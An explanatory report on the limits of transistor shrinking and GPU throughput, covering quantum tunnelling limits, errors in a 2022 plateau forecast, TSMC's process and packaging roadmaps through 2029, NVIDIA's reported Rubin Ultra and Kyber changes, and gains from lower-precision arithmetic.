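In a field-effect transistor, a strip of semiconductor called the channel joins two terminals, the source and the drain. The gate sits over the channel, separated by a thin insulating layer. In a FinFET, the standard design in leading chips from about 2012 until the 2 nm generation, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides.

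Hobbhahn and Besiroglu based their size limit on published estimates, but those estimates concern different parts of the transistor:

| Smallest size | Part of the transistor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.5 nm | gate length | a component needs at least one atom, and the pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats about every 0.5 nm |
| 0.7 nm | fin width | a laboratory device with a fin one molecular layer thick |
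| 1.3 nm | insulator thickness | 0.7 nm for a perfect oxide layer, plus 0.6 nm for rough surfaces |
| 3 nm | gate length | a 2010 assessment of silicon technology |

The hard floor of 0.7 nm comes from the second row. *A FinFET with one atomic layer channel* (2020) describes fins made from single-layer crystals such as molybdenum disulphide, about 0.6 nm thick. The devices passed up to ten million times as much current when on as when off, so a channel that thin can work as a switch. But the experiment doesn't show that the channel's length, the distance the current travels from source to drain, can shrink to 0.7 nm, and the fins weren't made of silicon.

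The insulator estimate has a different weakness. Electrons leak through very thin silicon dioxide, which once looked like a barrier to further shrinking. Manufacturers got around it by switching to insulators such as hafnium oxide, which let the gate control the channel just as strongly through a thicker layer (*The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era*, 2025).

The distance from source to drain faces a more stubborn limit, quantum tunnelling. An electron can pass through an energy barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, and the chance rises exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. In a transistor that is switched off, the channel is the barrier. For a barrier of constant height, the probability is roughly

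P = exp(−2L √(2mE) / ħ),

where L is the length of the barrier, E its height, m the effective mass of an electron in the material and ħ the reduced Planck constant.

In *Fundamental constraints for the length of the MOSFET conduction channel*, Strikha, Kurchak and Morozovska (2020) retrace how this formula yields a minimum channel length. They start from the lowest energy barrier that could separate a transistor's on and off states at room temperature, about 0.017 electronvolts, and require that fewer than half of the electrons tunnel through it. This gives a minimum channel length of 1.2 nm for silicon.

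They argue that this estimate of the minimum channel length is too small because it ignores the voltage between source and drain. That voltage tilts the barrier, so electrons have to tunnel through only part of the channel. Allowing for the tilt makes the minimum two to three times longer, or about 2.4 to 3.6 nm.

Even this permits far too much leakage for a chip with billions of transistors. With a more typical barrier of 0.3 electronvolts and a tolerance of one electron in a million, the simple formula gives 5.6 nm. Detailed simulations that Strikha and colleagues cite are consistent with this. With a 12 nm gate, almost all the leakage goes over the barrier. At 7 nm a significant part tunnels through it, and at 5 nm the gate can no longer control the current properly.

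Other estimates for silicon are similar. In 1997, *Nanoscale Field-Effect Transistors* put the minimum length at about 4 nm for memory cells. *The Transistor Cliff* (Constantin, 2023) cites a 2015 estimate of 4 to 5 nm, based on the point at which random heat would switch transistors on and off. According to Natarajan's *Intel Foundry is Paving the Way Towards the Trillion Transistor Chip*, Intel researchers came close to these lengths in practice, reporting in 2024 that silicon transistors with 6 nm gates performed well.

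Electrons tunnel less in materials where they have a higher effective mass, so transistors made from these materials could shrink further. *Two-Dimensional Semiconductors for State-of-the-Art Complementary Field-Effect Transistors and Integrated Circuits* describes a molybdenum disulphide transistor whose gate is a carbon nanotube 1 nm wide. In simulations, however, its effective channel was 3.9 nm long when the transistor was off.

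A silicon gate therefore probably can't shrink much below 5 nm. The 2022 model puts the limit between about 0.9 and 2.8 nm, which the paper describes as consistent with a tunnelling limit of 1 to 3 nm. If process size meant gate length, the model's limit would be too low by a factor of two or more.

### Process size as a substitute for length

Process size is a commercial label, not a measure of gate length, as the dimensions of TSMC's 3 nm family showed. The model uses this label as its input but assumes it stops shrinking at a limit set by a physical length.

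Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledge that process size seems to be "a made-up term". They use it anyway because in past chips it very closely tracked the transistor's smallest dimension, either gate length or fin width, so projecting process size gives similar results to projecting that dimension. They also point out that when the smallest dimension reaches its limit, larger ones may still have room to shrink.

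The correlation supports using process size to predict performance, but not to find the limit, because two quantities can be correlated even if one is always four times the other. If the estimate of a 12 nm gate is right, the gate at 3 nm is about four times as long as the label suggests. At the same ratio, a 5 nm gate would correspond to a label of about 1.25 nm, close to the model's median of 1.5 nm. The limit is too small and the label understates the real length, but these mistakes may largely cancel, so the predicted date could be about right for gate length even though the reasoning behind it is wrong.

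But the nanometer labels of chip processes can keep falling after transistor gates stop shrinking. IBM (2026) announced a "0.7 nm" process in June, the same number as the model's hard floor, and expects production to be possible in about five years.

Transistor dimensions are much larger than the labels of process nodes suggest. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) gives a gate pitch of 42 to 45 nm, compared with 45 to 48 nm for IBM's 2 nm process. It calculates that density roughly doubles, to as many as 548 million transistors per square millimetre, mainly because IBM stacks one transistor above another. If the labels were lengths, going from 2 nm to 0.7 nm would multiply density by about eight. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) describes a roadmap from imec, a Belgian chip research centre,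 on which the labels reach 0.2 nm around 2041, less than the distance between neighbouring atoms in silicon.

The 2022 data already showed signs of this gap. The length in the labels halved every 4.76 years, which would imply that area halved every 2.38 years and density rose about 18-fold in a decade. But the number of transistors per GPU doubled every 2.68 years, a 13-fold rise over the decade, while average die area roughly doubled, so density rose between six- and sevenfold.

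Hobbhahn and Besiroglu state that the square of process size halved every 3.23 years. This appears to be an arithmetic slip for 2.38 years, and it affects one of their arguments. They reasoned that the number of cores had grown faster than transistor area had shrunk, so the core trend already included the effect of larger dies. With the corrected figure, the process-size labels imply that transistor area shrank faster than the number of cores grew, so the comparison no longer supports that conclusion. Using measured transistor density, which determines how many cores fit on a die, would have avoided the problem.

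### Tensor cores, stacking and larger chips

The model excludes tensor cores. The H100's tensor cores already reached throughput within about 1 percent of the top of the predicted range in 2022, though at FP16 rather than FP32.

Tensor cores compete with ordinary cores for silicon, so every transistor used for a tensor core raises the number of transistors per ordinary core. NVIDIA could reverse this by removing tensor cores, but its AI customers would lose far more throughput than they gained. FP32 performance could stall well before ordinary cores reach their minimum size because NVIDIA has better uses for the transistors, so a plateau in FP32 performance would not by itself confirm the model.

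Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledge that they also leave out stacking, in which manufacturers put transistors or whole dies on top of one another. They cite a 2021 estimate by the writer Veedrac that density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending largely on whether stacking works at low cost. Constantin considers it moderately likely that 3D designs will keep Moore's law going until 2040, and treats a complete stop by 2030 as the more pessimistic scenario.

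According to the equation, stacking two layers of transistors would double the number of cores and multiply the throughput ceiling by 1.89, if the number of transistors per core stayed the same. Four layers would multiply it by 3.6. The predicted range for the ceiling spans a factor of ten, so a few layers would move it by less than its existing uncertainty. Stacking would overturn the forecast only if manufacturers could add many layers, and each layer needs power and cooling.

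The model's ceiling could also be too high because the model has no explicit term for heat, although some of the size estimates behind it take heat into account. The H100 performs about 96 billion FP32 operations per joule on its ordinary cores. At that efficiency, a GPU delivering 10^15 FLOP/s would draw more than 10 kilowatts. The upper end of the range therefore depends on energy savings of the kind Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu later studied in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*.

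Larger chips are another way past the ceiling. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu argue that even a tenfold increase in die area would raise performance only 3.2 times, the square root of ten. They rely on Pollack's rule, that a processor's performance grows with the square root of its complexity. But the rule describes making a single core more complex. A GPU ten times as large could hold ten times as many cores, as they note in a footnote, and their equation would then give 8.3 times the throughput.

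Their stronger reply is that a larger GPU also costs more, so it doesn't give buyers more computing power per dollar. The same is true of packages that join several dies, such as Rubin, whose 130 TFLOP/s is already above the bottom of the predicted range. If the goal is to predict price-performance, a ceiling per GPU is the wrong quantity to forecast, because manufacturers can raise the ceiling by selling more silicon as one product.

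### The error in the per-dollar figure

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu did not model prices, but they converted their performance ceiling into price-performance. Assuming constant prices and three years of use, they give 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, which is too high by a factor of thousands or tens of thousands.

Three years last 9.5 × 10^7 seconds. A GPU running at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for that long performs

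9.5 × 10^21 to 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP,

which rounds to the published range. The figure is therefore the total output of one GPU over three years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu appear to have left out the division by its price, so the result would be correct only for a GPU that costs one dollar.

Assuming three years at full use, the ceiling is 3.2 × 10^17 to 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar at $30,000, a typical price for an H100 in 2023. For a hypothetical $1,000 graphics card with the same throughput, it would be 9.5 × 10^18 to 9.5 × 10^19. An H100 offers 2.1 × 10^17 FP32 operations per dollar on the same basis.

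Any forecast that uses the published number will be badly wrong. That number implies that a billion dollars spent on GPUs at the ceiling would buy 10^31 to 10^32 FLOP. At $30,000 per GPU, the same money would buy 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, about 30,000 times less.

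## The case that shrinking slows while packages grow

Chip manufacturers expect transistors to keep shrinking around 2030, but slowly. TSMC has announced new processes through 2029, and the main ones still pack more transistors into each square millimetre. But density now rises only about 6 to 7 percent a year, compared with the 41 percent needed to double it every two years. Manufacturers plan to make up part of the difference by putting more silicon into each package.

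NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agrees about the slowdown, saying in his March 2026 keynote that "Moore's Law has run out of steam" (NVIDIA, 2026). Huang has a commercial reason to stress this, since NVIDIA sells design improvements that don't depend on smaller transistors. TSMC has the opposite interest because it sells the smaller transistors, but its own figures also support a slowdown.

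### TSMC's processes from N3 to A12

TSMC replaced the FinFET with the nanosheet transistor in N2, its 2 nm process. The channel of a nanosheet transistor is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate covers all four sides of each sheet, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. TSMC advertised N2 as about 15 percent denser than N3E, with either 10 to 15 percent more speed or 25 to 30 percent less power. Volume production of N2 began in late 2025.

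The later processes all use nanosheets. TSMC (2025) introduced A14, and TSMC (2026) added A13, A12 and N2U. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists the stated gains. Two of them are measured against N2P, a refined version of N2.

| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Density | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
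| A16 | 2027 | N2P | +7–10% (whole chip) | +8–10% | −15–20% |
| N2U | 2028 | N2P | +2–3% (logic) | +3–4% | −8–10% |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | +20% (whole chip), +23% (logic) | +10–15% | −25–30% |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | +6% | no figure | no figure |
| A12 | 2029 | A16 | "denser" | "higher" | "lower" |

A designer can take the full speed gain, the full power saving or part of each. GPU designers need part of the power saving to run the extra transistors. A14 fits 23 percent more logic into the same area, and at unchanged speed each transistor uses 25 to 30 percent less power. Power per square millimetre therefore falls by 8 to 14 percent, so a designer can run all the added transistors and still have a little power left for a faster clock.

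A16 gets its gains mainly from a change in wiring. In earlier processes, the metal layers above the transistors carry both signals and power. A16 moves the power wires to the back of the wafer, which frees space for signals on the front and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. This suits large AI chips, which draw very high currents, but it costs more. According to a report relayed by Design & Reuse's *TSMC's roadmap shows most chipmakers moving from 2nm straight to A14*, most customers will skip A16.

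TSMC now plans a new process for phones and personal computers every year, and one for AI and other high-performance chips every two years. A16 and A12 are on the two-year schedule. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC senior vice president, told Tom's Hardware that A16 would be ready in 2026 but that volume production would be in 2027 because of customers' plans. TSMC had previously listed A16 for 2026.

A14 appears to be on time. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, reported in November that TSMC had released a nearly final design kit, the rules and models engineers need to lay out a chip. ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS's *TSMC plant A14-Serienstart für 2028 und CoWoS mit bis zu 24 HBM-Stacks* (2026) puts pilot production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. In TSMC's latest comparison, A14 offers up to 14 percent more speed or 23 percent less power than N2P. The power saving is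 smaller than the one announced in 2025, presumably because N2P already improves on N2.

A13 is an optical shrink of A14, meaning that TSMC prints the same layout about 3 percent smaller in each direction. The chip therefore takes up about 6 percent less area (0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94). Much of A13's appeal is that customers can reuse their A14 designs almost unchanged.

GPUs adopt new processes years after they enter production. TSMC's 5 nm family entered production in 2020, and NVIDIA's H100 used it in 2022. The 3 nm family reached volume production in December 2022, and NVIDIA first used it for a datacenter GPU in 2026, with Rubin. Even if the lag shrinks to one year, the GPUs on sale in 2030 will use processes that TSMC has already announced, so a surprise in transistor research would come too late to change them much.

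### Density growth per year

TSMC's announced gains translate into annual growth as follows. From N2 in 2025 to A13 in 2029, logic density rises by a factor of

1.23 × 1.06 = 1.30,

which is 6.9 percent a year over four years. Using A14's whole-chip gain of 20 percent instead gives a factor of 1.27, or 6.2 percent a year. At these rates, density doubles every 10 to 11.5 years.

The AI schedule implies a similar density gain. TSMC has not published figures for A12, but Tom's Hardware expects it to improve on A16 about as much as A14 improves on N2. Combined with A16's gain of 7 to 10 percent over N2P, that would make A12, due in 2029, roughly 1.3 times as dense as N2P.

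Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would quadruple density over the same four years, but the growth GPUs have achieved is a fairer comparison. The data behind the 2022 plateau forecast imply that transistor density in GPUs rose six- to sevenfold per decade between 2006 and 2021, or about 20 percent a year. TSMC's plans for 2025 to 2029 imply 6.5 percent a year, about a third of that rate, which would raise density only 1.9 times over a decade.

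Most of the slowdown happened before N2. The densest logic blocks in N3E were 1.56 times as dense as those in the 5 nm process of 2020, a gain of 16 percent a year. The step from N3E to N2 increased density by about 15 percent over two years, or 7 percent a year. A14 continues at this slower pace, so TSMC's published plans include neither a further slowdown nor a recovery before 2030.

All these gains are TSMC's own targets for standard test layouts. A GPU designer who chooses larger, faster building blocks will get a different density. If A13 arrived in 2030 instead of 2029, annual growth in logic density from N2 would fall from 6.9 to 5.4 percent.

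### On-chip memory starts shrinking again

On-chip memory (SRAM) has almost stopped shrinking. An SRAM cell stores one bit, usually in six transistors. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) reports that the area of TSMC's SRAM cells has barely changed since the 5 nm process of 2020. This is a problem for GPUs, which keep data in SRAM to avoid slower access to the memory stacks outside the die. When logic shrinks and SRAM does not, memory takes up a growing share of an expensive die.

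A14 should end the standstill in SRAM cell size. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* reports a target of less than 0.017 square micrometres per cell, at least 19 percent below the 0.021 at 2 nm. Design & Reuse also reports that SRAM density for complete memory blocks, which include the circuits that read and write the cells, rises by 28 percent over N2P to 48 million bits per square millimetre. TSMC also expects 38 percent more bandwidth per unit of SRAM area and 24 percent better energy efficiency, according to ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS.

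TSMC's whole-chip figures show how much this contributes. They assume a chip that is 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits, which handle continuous signals such as those on external connections. If these are shares of area, and SRAM gains 28 percent, the new area is

0.5 ÷ 1.23 + 0.3 ÷ 1.28 + 0.2 ÷ a,

where a is the gain in analog density. TSMC's stated 20 percent gain for the whole chip then implies that analog circuits become only about 4 percent denser. If SRAM had stayed the same size, the chip as a whole would have gained 11 percent instead of 20.

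By the same arithmetic, a chip with this mix gained only about 22 percent in density between the 5 nm process and N3E, assuming that neither SRAM nor analog circuits shrank. The slowdown since N3E is therefore much milder for a whole chip than for logic alone. However, SRAM has resumed shrinking for only one step after a long pause, and its cells became denser by less than 3 percent a year from 2020 to 2028.

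### Lithography and the 2028 forecast

Manufacturers print the smallest features with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The narrowest line that a machine can print in a regular pattern is

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the technique but can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

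Current EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, so their absolute limit is a half-pitch of 10.2 nm. The tightest wires in N3E are already close to it, with a half-pitch of 11.5 nm. To print finer patterns, a manufacturer can expose the same layer several times with shifted masks, which adds time and cost, or buy a High-NA machine, whose aperture of 0.55 lowers the limit to 6.1 nm.

TSMC will not use High-NA machines for any process through 2029. Zhang told Tom's Hardware that the company's engineers keep finding ways to continue without them and that the machines are "very, very expensive". Intel plans to use them for its 14A process from 2027 or 2028. TSMC's choice leaves it with one unused tool for shrinking transistors after 2029. It also suggests that finer lines are no longer worth their price to the largest manufacturer, so cost could end shrinking well before it reaches a physical limit.

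High-NA machines also halve the reticle limit, the largest area a machine can expose at once, from 858 square millimetres (26 by 33 mm) on an ordinary EUV machine to 429. A die as large as the H100's would need two exposures joined with great precision, so GPU makers would probably divide their designs into smaller dies.

The 2020 edition of the IRDS, the industry roadmap, forecast that the main dimensions of transistors would stop shrinking around 2028. TSMC's schedule still has A13 shrinking every dimension in 2029, but by only 3 percent. Zhang also describes A13 and A12 as involving "significant geometric scaling", without giving measurements for A12. A complete stop in 2028 now looks unlikely, but it still looks reasonable to expect that shrinking will nearly stop.

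Density can also rise when the main dimensions stay the same. The width of a logic block depends on the spacing between gates, and its height depends on how many wires run across it. The gate spacing has stayed near 48 nm from the 3 nm generation to the 2 nm generation, but designers have made the blocks shorter. Reducing the height from six wires to five saves 17 percent of the area even if no wire or gate gets smaller. This method has a limit too, since each block needs enough wires to connect its transistors.

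### Stacked transistors and new materials

Every logic circuit in today's chips uses two kinds of transistor: n-type, which switches on when the gate voltage is high, and p-type, which switches on when it is low. The two normally sit side by side, but a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks one on top of the other, which can save up to half the area without making either transistor smaller.

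Nenni (2026), in *Dr. Y.J. Mii on TSMC Technology Leadership in 2026*, reports that TSMC has built early CFET circuits and a smaller SRAM design based on them. The company has not given a production date. IBM's stacked "0.7 nm" design is the most concrete indication of how much density stacking could add. It would fit up to 548 million transistors per square millimetre, 2.5 times the density of N3E's densest blocks. If production begins in 2031, as IBM thinks possible, density would have grown 12 percent a year from 2023. That is faster than TSMC's plans through 2029 but well below the historical 20 percent. IBM has no large factories, so another company would have to turn the design into a product.

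TSMC is also testing channels made of two-dimensional materials, crystals only one or a few atoms thick. Their thinness helps the gate control a shorter channel. Wires need new materials as well, because a wire's resistance rises as it gets narrower. Nenni describes work on lower-resistance copper, air gaps between wires to reduce the charge the wires store, and conductors made of two-dimensional materials.

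The research centre imec expects stacked transistors to follow nanosheets, and two-dimensional channels to come later. Its 2022 roadmap placed the "0.2 nm" label in 2036, and the 2026 edition places it around 2041. The date slipped by about five years in four years, which is a reason to treat the distant parts of the roadmap as research goals.

Veedrac's 2021 estimate of a 20- to 100-fold rise in density is far more optimistic. Most of that rise would have to come from stacking. Suppose the starting point is the 5 nm process, the best available at the time. N3E, N2 and the steps to A13 together multiply logic density by about

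1.56 × 1.15 × 1.30 = 2.3.

Placing one transistor of each pair above the other could double this to 4.7. Manufacturers would need about four layers of such circuits to reach 20, and about 21 layers to reach 100.

Flash memory already has hundreds of layers, so tall stacks are possible. But flash manufacturers deposit many layers and then etch holes through them together, which spreads the cost of the most expensive steps across all the layers. Each layer of a logic chip needs its own detailed pattern, so every added layer raises the cost. Logic circuits also produce much more heat than flash. Veedrac's upper estimate is therefore better read as a geometric limit than as a forecast. At TSMC's current pace of 6 to 7 percent a year, even a 20-fold rise would take more than 40 years.

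### More dies in a package

Putting more silicon into a GPU avoids the wait for denser transistors. The reticle limit prevents manufacturers from simply printing a larger die in one exposure, and defects would make such a die uneconomical anyway. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

yield = exp(−defect density × area).

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, for instance, a die of 8 square centimetres has a 45 percent chance of being perfect, and a die twice as large has a 20 percent chance. GPU makers sell many imperfect dies by switching off the faulty cores, but large dies still waste silicon. Making two smaller dies separately, testing them and joining only the good ones wastes less.

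TSMC joins GPU dies with a technology called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Engineers place the dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on an interposer, a thin base containing very fine wires. They then mount the interposer on a larger board-like substrate, which connects it to the rest of the computer. The fine wires let two dies exchange data fast enough for software to treat them as one GPU.

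TSMC gives the size of these packages as a multiple of the reticle limit. The figure covers the whole interposer, including the memory, so a 5.5-reticle package does not hold 5.5 full-size GPU dies. TSMC lists the following sizes:

| Package | Date | Area | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS, 5.5 reticles | in production in 2026 | about 4,700 mm² | GPU dies and memory |
| CoWoS, 14 reticles | 2028 | about 12,000 mm² | about 10 large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks |
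| CoWoS, more than 14 reticles | 2029 | more than 12,000 mm² | up to 24 HBM stacks, according to ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS |
| SoW-X, 40 reticles | 2029 | about 34,000 mm² | a system built across a wafer |

A 14-reticle interposer would be about 11 cm on each side. SoW-X (system on wafer) would have almost half the area of a standard 300 mm wafer.

Going from Rubin's two dies to ten would raise throughput per package much more than any planned process. A fivefold increase in silicon equals about 25 years of density growth at TSMC's current pace. Each Rubin die delivers 65 TFLOP/s at FP32. If N2 and A14 together allowed 1.38 times as many cores per die at the same clock speed, ten dies would deliver about 900 TFLOP/s, close to the top of the range predicted in 2022 for the ceiling. A single die could still be near the bottom of that range. Whether larger packages also lower the cost of each operation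 depends on wafer and assembly prices.

TSMC's packaging dates are less dependable than its process dates. In April 2025, TSMC planned volume production of SoW-X for 2027, but a year later it gave 2029 for the 40-reticle version. The 2025 plan also included a 9.5-reticle CoWoS package in 2027, which TSMC did not mention in its 2026 announcement.

### The four-die Rubin Ultra

NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra was to be the first big test of larger packages. As of March 2026, NVIDIA planned to give it four GPU dies and 1 TB of memory and to sell it from 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs*, 2026). Huang said in his keynote that month that the chip was "taping out", meaning its finished layout was being sent to the factory.

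Two weeks later, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that production planning remained centred on two dies. Four dies would have required a package of 7.5 to 8 reticles, which would have seriously affected yield and cost. In June, the analyst firm SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die version. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, SemiAnalysis attributed the decision to "manufacturing execution concerns". The two-die replacement would have about half the performance and eight memory stacks instead of 16.

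The reports mention difficulties with yield, warping and heat. Yield falls because each extra part is another chance for assembly to fail. Suppose every die and memory stack attaches correctly 99.5 percent of the time, and one failure ruins the package. Then 95 percent of packages work with two dies and eight memory stacks, 90 percent with four dies and 16 stacks, and 86 percent with ten dies and 20 stacks. Each failure in a larger package also wastes more dies and memory stacks that had passed testing. Manufacturers can repair some faults, but the cost of failures still grows faster than the package.

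Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin, Rubin Ultra platforms facing design spec issues* also gives warping as a reason. Packages are heated and cooled during assembly, and they bend as they cool because the substrate expands and contracts several times as much as silicon. For a given curvature, the height of the bend grows with the square of the package's width, so a square package of 14 reticles would bend about 2.5 times as far as one of 5.5 reticles. A bend of a fraction of a millimetre can break some of the thousands of tiny connections underneath.

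Larger packages are harder to cool because a cold plate has to stay in close contact with every die and memory stack, even when the surface isn't flat. A package with four dies also produces about twice as much heat as one with two.

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* describes an alternative to the large package, which is to place two packages of two dies each on the same board. The board would offer the computing power and memory planned for the original GPU. However, data moving between the packages would have to cross the board over links that are slower and use more energy than the wires in an interposer.

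The cancelled package was about 40 percent larger than the largest that TSMC was producing in 2026. The ten-die package planned for 2028 is almost twice the size of the cancelled one. If NVIDIA could not reliably manufacture a four-die package for 2027, a ten-die package a year later is doubtful. TSMC has not scaled back its plans, though. In November 2026, five months after the reported cancellation, it presented its plan for packages with 24 memory stacks.

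GPUs would need far fewer than ten dies to maintain their earlier growth in transistor count. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of transistors per GPU grew 30 percent a year. Continuing that trend from Rubin's 336 billion transistors in 2026 would require about 945 billion in 2030. With the density gains of A16 or A14, a full-size die would hold 205 to 230 billion, so NVIDIA would need four or five dies. If GPUs still had two dies in 2030, transistor counts would have grown only 5 to 8 percent a year since Rubin. The case that packages can compensate for slower shrinking therefore depends mostly on whether manufacturers can solve the problems of making four-die packages by 2030.

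NVIDIA had not confirmed the new design by mid-July 2026. Asked about its plans, it said only "Our roadmap is intact". *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) notes that this could mean the original roadmap or a revised one. Later that month, Huang promised "giant amounts" of the ordinary Rubin systems but did not address the reported delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). The evidence for the cancellation therefore comes from SemiAnalysis and earlier supply-chain reports, which agree with each other.

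### Linking packages in a rack

The reply about the roadmap concerned Kyber, the rack NVIDIA designed for Rubin Ultra. Training and running large models takes many GPUs, and the work goes faster when they can exchange data directly. NVIDIA's current Oberon rack links 72 GPU packages this way. Kyber would link 144, but SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that it had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028.

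The reported cause is the rigid circuit board that Kyber uses, instead of the cables in earlier racks, to connect the trays of GPUs to the switches that route their data. Tom's Hardware cites descriptions of a board of almost one square metre with 78 layers of wiring. A version with cables would need more than 20,000 of them. Copper traces lose signal quality as the number of layers rises, and the board has to carry very fast signals within tight electrical tolerances.

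NVIDIA had a stopgap that joined two Oberon racks back to back. SemiAnalysis reported that the company dropped it after large customers objected to running two cabinets as one machine.

Together, the two reported changes cut the number of GPU dies connected within a rack to a quarter. A Kyber rack of 144 packages with four dies each would have connected 576 dies, while an Oberon rack of 72 packages with two dies each connects 144. The delay doesn't reduce the computing power for sale by the same factor, because customers can still buy as many GPUs as NVIDIA can make. But programs spread over more than 144 dies must use slower connections between racks until at least 2028.

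Light could eventually replace copper for these links. TSMC planned to start production in 2026 of an optical unit that sits inside the package. It expects the unit to be twice as power-efficient as an optical module plugged into the circuit board, with a tenth of the delay. SemiAnalysis doesn't expect NVIDIA's optical switches for linking GPUs to be fully ready for production before Feynman, the GPU generation after Rubin.

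### Stacked GPU dies

Feynman, which NVIDIA plans for 2028, is also supposed to add silicon by stacking GPU dies on top of one another, according to heise's report on NVIDIA's roadmap, *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026). Unlike in a CFET, where manufacturers stack individual transistors within one die, here they finish the dies separately and then bond them together.

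Stacking makes the package smaller for a given amount of silicon, so it eases the warping problem. Signals also take less time and energy, because they cross only a fraction of a millimetre between stacked dies, whereas they may have to travel several millimetres between neighbouring ones. TSMC plans to offer stacks of two A14 dies in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as its stacks of N2 dies.

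The main obstacle to stacking GPU dies is that heat from the lower dies has to pass through the upper ones to reach the cooler. According to heise, manufacturers have not solved this for mass production. AMD already sells processors that stack logic and cache memory, but cache produces little heat. Two stacked GPU dies running at full speed are much harder to cool.

Feynman could draw more than 2,000 watts. As a rough illustration, suppose two full-size dies produce 1,000 watts each. Side by side, they release about 1.25 watts per square millimetre, within the range of 1.2 to 1.8 that Sun and colleagues found for most processor generations up to 2019. If they are stacked, the same heat must leave through half the area, at 2.5 watts per square millimetre. NVIDIA could reduce this figure by lowering the clock speed or by filling one of the dies mostly with memory, but either choice would give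 up some of the throughput the extra silicon was meant to add. The company has not described how it will cool the stack.

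## The case that lower precision and specialised circuits keep throughput growing

Larger packages and stacked dies add silicon to a GPU. NVIDIA also tries to get more arithmetic out of each piece of silicon by using shorter numbers and circuits designed for matrix multiplication. William Dally, the company's chief scientist, said in a 2026 talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* that a single GPU's speed on AI work had risen 5,000-fold in 12 years. He credited better manufacturing processes with only a factor of three. On this view, if transistors stopped shrinking around 2030, GPUs would lose only a minor source of growth.

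Huang had made a similar argument in 2018, when he told an NVIDIA conference that GPUs were following "a new law", with faster progress than Moore's law. IEEE Spectrum soon named it Huang's law, according to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*. The gains are real, but NVIDIA can't repeat some of the largest ones many more times.

### Shorter numbers and larger instructions

A circuit multiplies two n-bit numbers much as people do long multiplication on paper. It multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, which takes n² logic gates, and then adds up the results, which takes roughly n² small adders. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 one-bit products, while multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16, so four 4-bit multipliers fit in the space of one 8-bit multiplier.

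To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit multiplies only their significant bits and adds their exponents. FP32 has 24 significant bits, FP16 has 11, the more precise version of FP8 has 4 and FP4 has 2, including a leading bit that the chip doesn't need to store. A multiplication therefore takes 576 one-bit products in FP32, 121 in FP16, 16 in that version of FP8 and 4 in FP4.

Halving precision saves less in the rest of the chip than in the multipliers. Each bit takes the same resources to store or move, so halving the bits only halves the resources needed. Tensor cores also still add up their products at high precision and output the result in FP32, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by NVIDIA researchers. Each halving should therefore multiply a whole chip's throughput by between two and four. The gain should move towards two as the multipliers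 become a small part of the circuit.

A GPU uses less energy per operation when each instruction does more arithmetic. For every instruction, the GPU has to fetch it, decode it and fetch its inputs. According to *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), these control steps use about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, based on figures for an old 45 nm process. The arithmetic in a single FP16 multiply-and-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, so control takes 95 percent of the energy. A tensor-core instruction that performs 128 operations uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, so control takes only 21 percent. Counting a multiply-and-add as two operations, the total energy per operation falls from 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of 14.

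Almost all of that gain has already been made. In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk, Dally put the overhead in current GPUs at about 11 percent, so removing all of it would save only about a tenth of the energy.

### Dally's breakdown of the thousandfold gain

In 2023, Dally divided a thousandfold gain over ten years into four factors, which Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, lists on NVIDIA's blog. Dally's 2024 slides extended the calculation to 12 years:

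| Source of gain | K20X (2012) to H100 (2022) | K20X (2012) to B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Second die | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The K20X performed about 4 trillion operations per second in FP32. The H100 reaches 4,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers, and the B200 reaches 20,000 trillion in FP4. The H100 and B200 figures assume sparsity.

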